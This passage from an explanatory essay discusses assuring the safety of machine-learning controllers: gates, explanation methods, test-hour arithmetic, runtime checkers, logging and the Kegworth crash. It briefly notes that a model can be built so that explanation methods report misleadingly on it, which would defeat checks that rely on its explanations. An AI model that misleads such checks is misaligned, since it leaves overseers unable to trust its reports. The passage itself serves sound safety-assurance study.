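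Adding up evidence can also be reasonable. Zabolotnii's proof doesn't cover noisy or continuous signals, and most sensor readings are both. The assurance measure for taxiing combined several weak signals into one probability, which is sensible because they all concern the same question. That probability can serve as one gate, while brake failure remains a separate gate. Adding up evidence becomes a problem when a good result on one question can offset a bad result on another.

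Gates also refuse some acceptable actions. If an action has to pass six gates, and each independently rejects 1% of acceptable actions, together they will refuse about 6%. As with heatmap alarms, that may be more than anyone will tolerate. All of Zabolotnii's cases were synthetic, and in a further test the full system did no better than a conventional design with the same capabilities.

### Explanations as supporting evidence

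Explanations are still useful because they can support some of the many claims in an assurance case besides the claim that the machine is safe. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and Lawton, 2022) concludes that explanation methods have a valuable role in assuring safety but are "not sufficient in themselves".

Explanation scores can help engineers find faults before testing does. This matters because testing proves little by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about 50%. Testing supports much stronger predictions if engineers already have strong reasons to think that a system contains no dangerous faults. A fault-free system never fails, so 95% confidence that a system is fault-free implies at least a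 95% chance that it will run without failure, however long it runs. With such confidence, *n* hours of failure-free testing can support a prediction about the next 10*n* hours.

A manufacturer could then proceed in stages. If the first small fleet will operate for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to start. Ten machines could complete that testing in about six weeks. The first year's operating record would then support a larger fleet in the second year.

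A surrogate that agrees with a network on 95% of test states supports a claim only about how closely the surrogate matches the network. An explanation score of this kind can't supply the 95% confidence that the calculation requires, which is confidence that the controller has no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such confidence comes from near-complete understanding of a design, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They acknowledge recent progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts but think it is still some way short of what assurance needs. Explanations that lead to repairs may well improve a controller, but nobody yet knows how to convert that improvement into a number of test hours.

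Explanations can also show that an assumption is false. For example, a heatmap centred on the edge of a shadow would undermine a safety argument that relies on a taxiing network following the centreline. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines the causes of uncertainty in such arguments and concludes that a combination of extensions to conventional safety methods "may go some way" to closing the gap with conventional systems. This suggests that no single technique would be enough.

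Sometimes software can check an explanation directly. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that rejects a loan application with the explanation that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A separate program can compare that explanation with the bank's policy and reject the decision if they conflict. If each of the cart's commands came with the distance at which the network would start to brake, then before the cart moved, a checker could reject any distance under 12 m. But these checks are reliable only if the explanation is accurate, and developers can build a model for which explanation methods give misleading results. A monitor that measures the actual distance to the obstacle doesn't rely on the network's reports.

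After an accident, investigators have no such substitute. Ward's *Interpretability techniques* separates understanding what went wrong from predicting and preventing future harm. A record of the system's reasons helps explain an accident even when it came too late to predict or prevent it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that logging may therefore count as a critical function itself. They mention the British Post Office's Horizon computer system, whose failures were very hard to demonstrate conclusively.

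*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes that manufacturers and hospitals use the output of SHAP, LIME and similar methods as evidence under the NHS's existing clinical safety standards, but describes adoption so far as "limited and largely conceptual". A SHAP value near zero may be a reason to investigate an input, but the impossibility theorem suggests that it shouldn't be the reason to record that the input has no effect.

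Accurate information can also fail to help the person who receives it. In the Kegworth air crash of January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737 and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew earlier versions of the aircraft, in which cabin air came from the right engine, so they shut down the right engine. Several instruments correctly pointed to the left engine and would have had an excellent fidelity score, but the pilots kept to their first idea. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that an AI co-pilot would have to recognise both the mechanical fault and the crew's mistaken belief, and direct their attention to the evidence against that belief.
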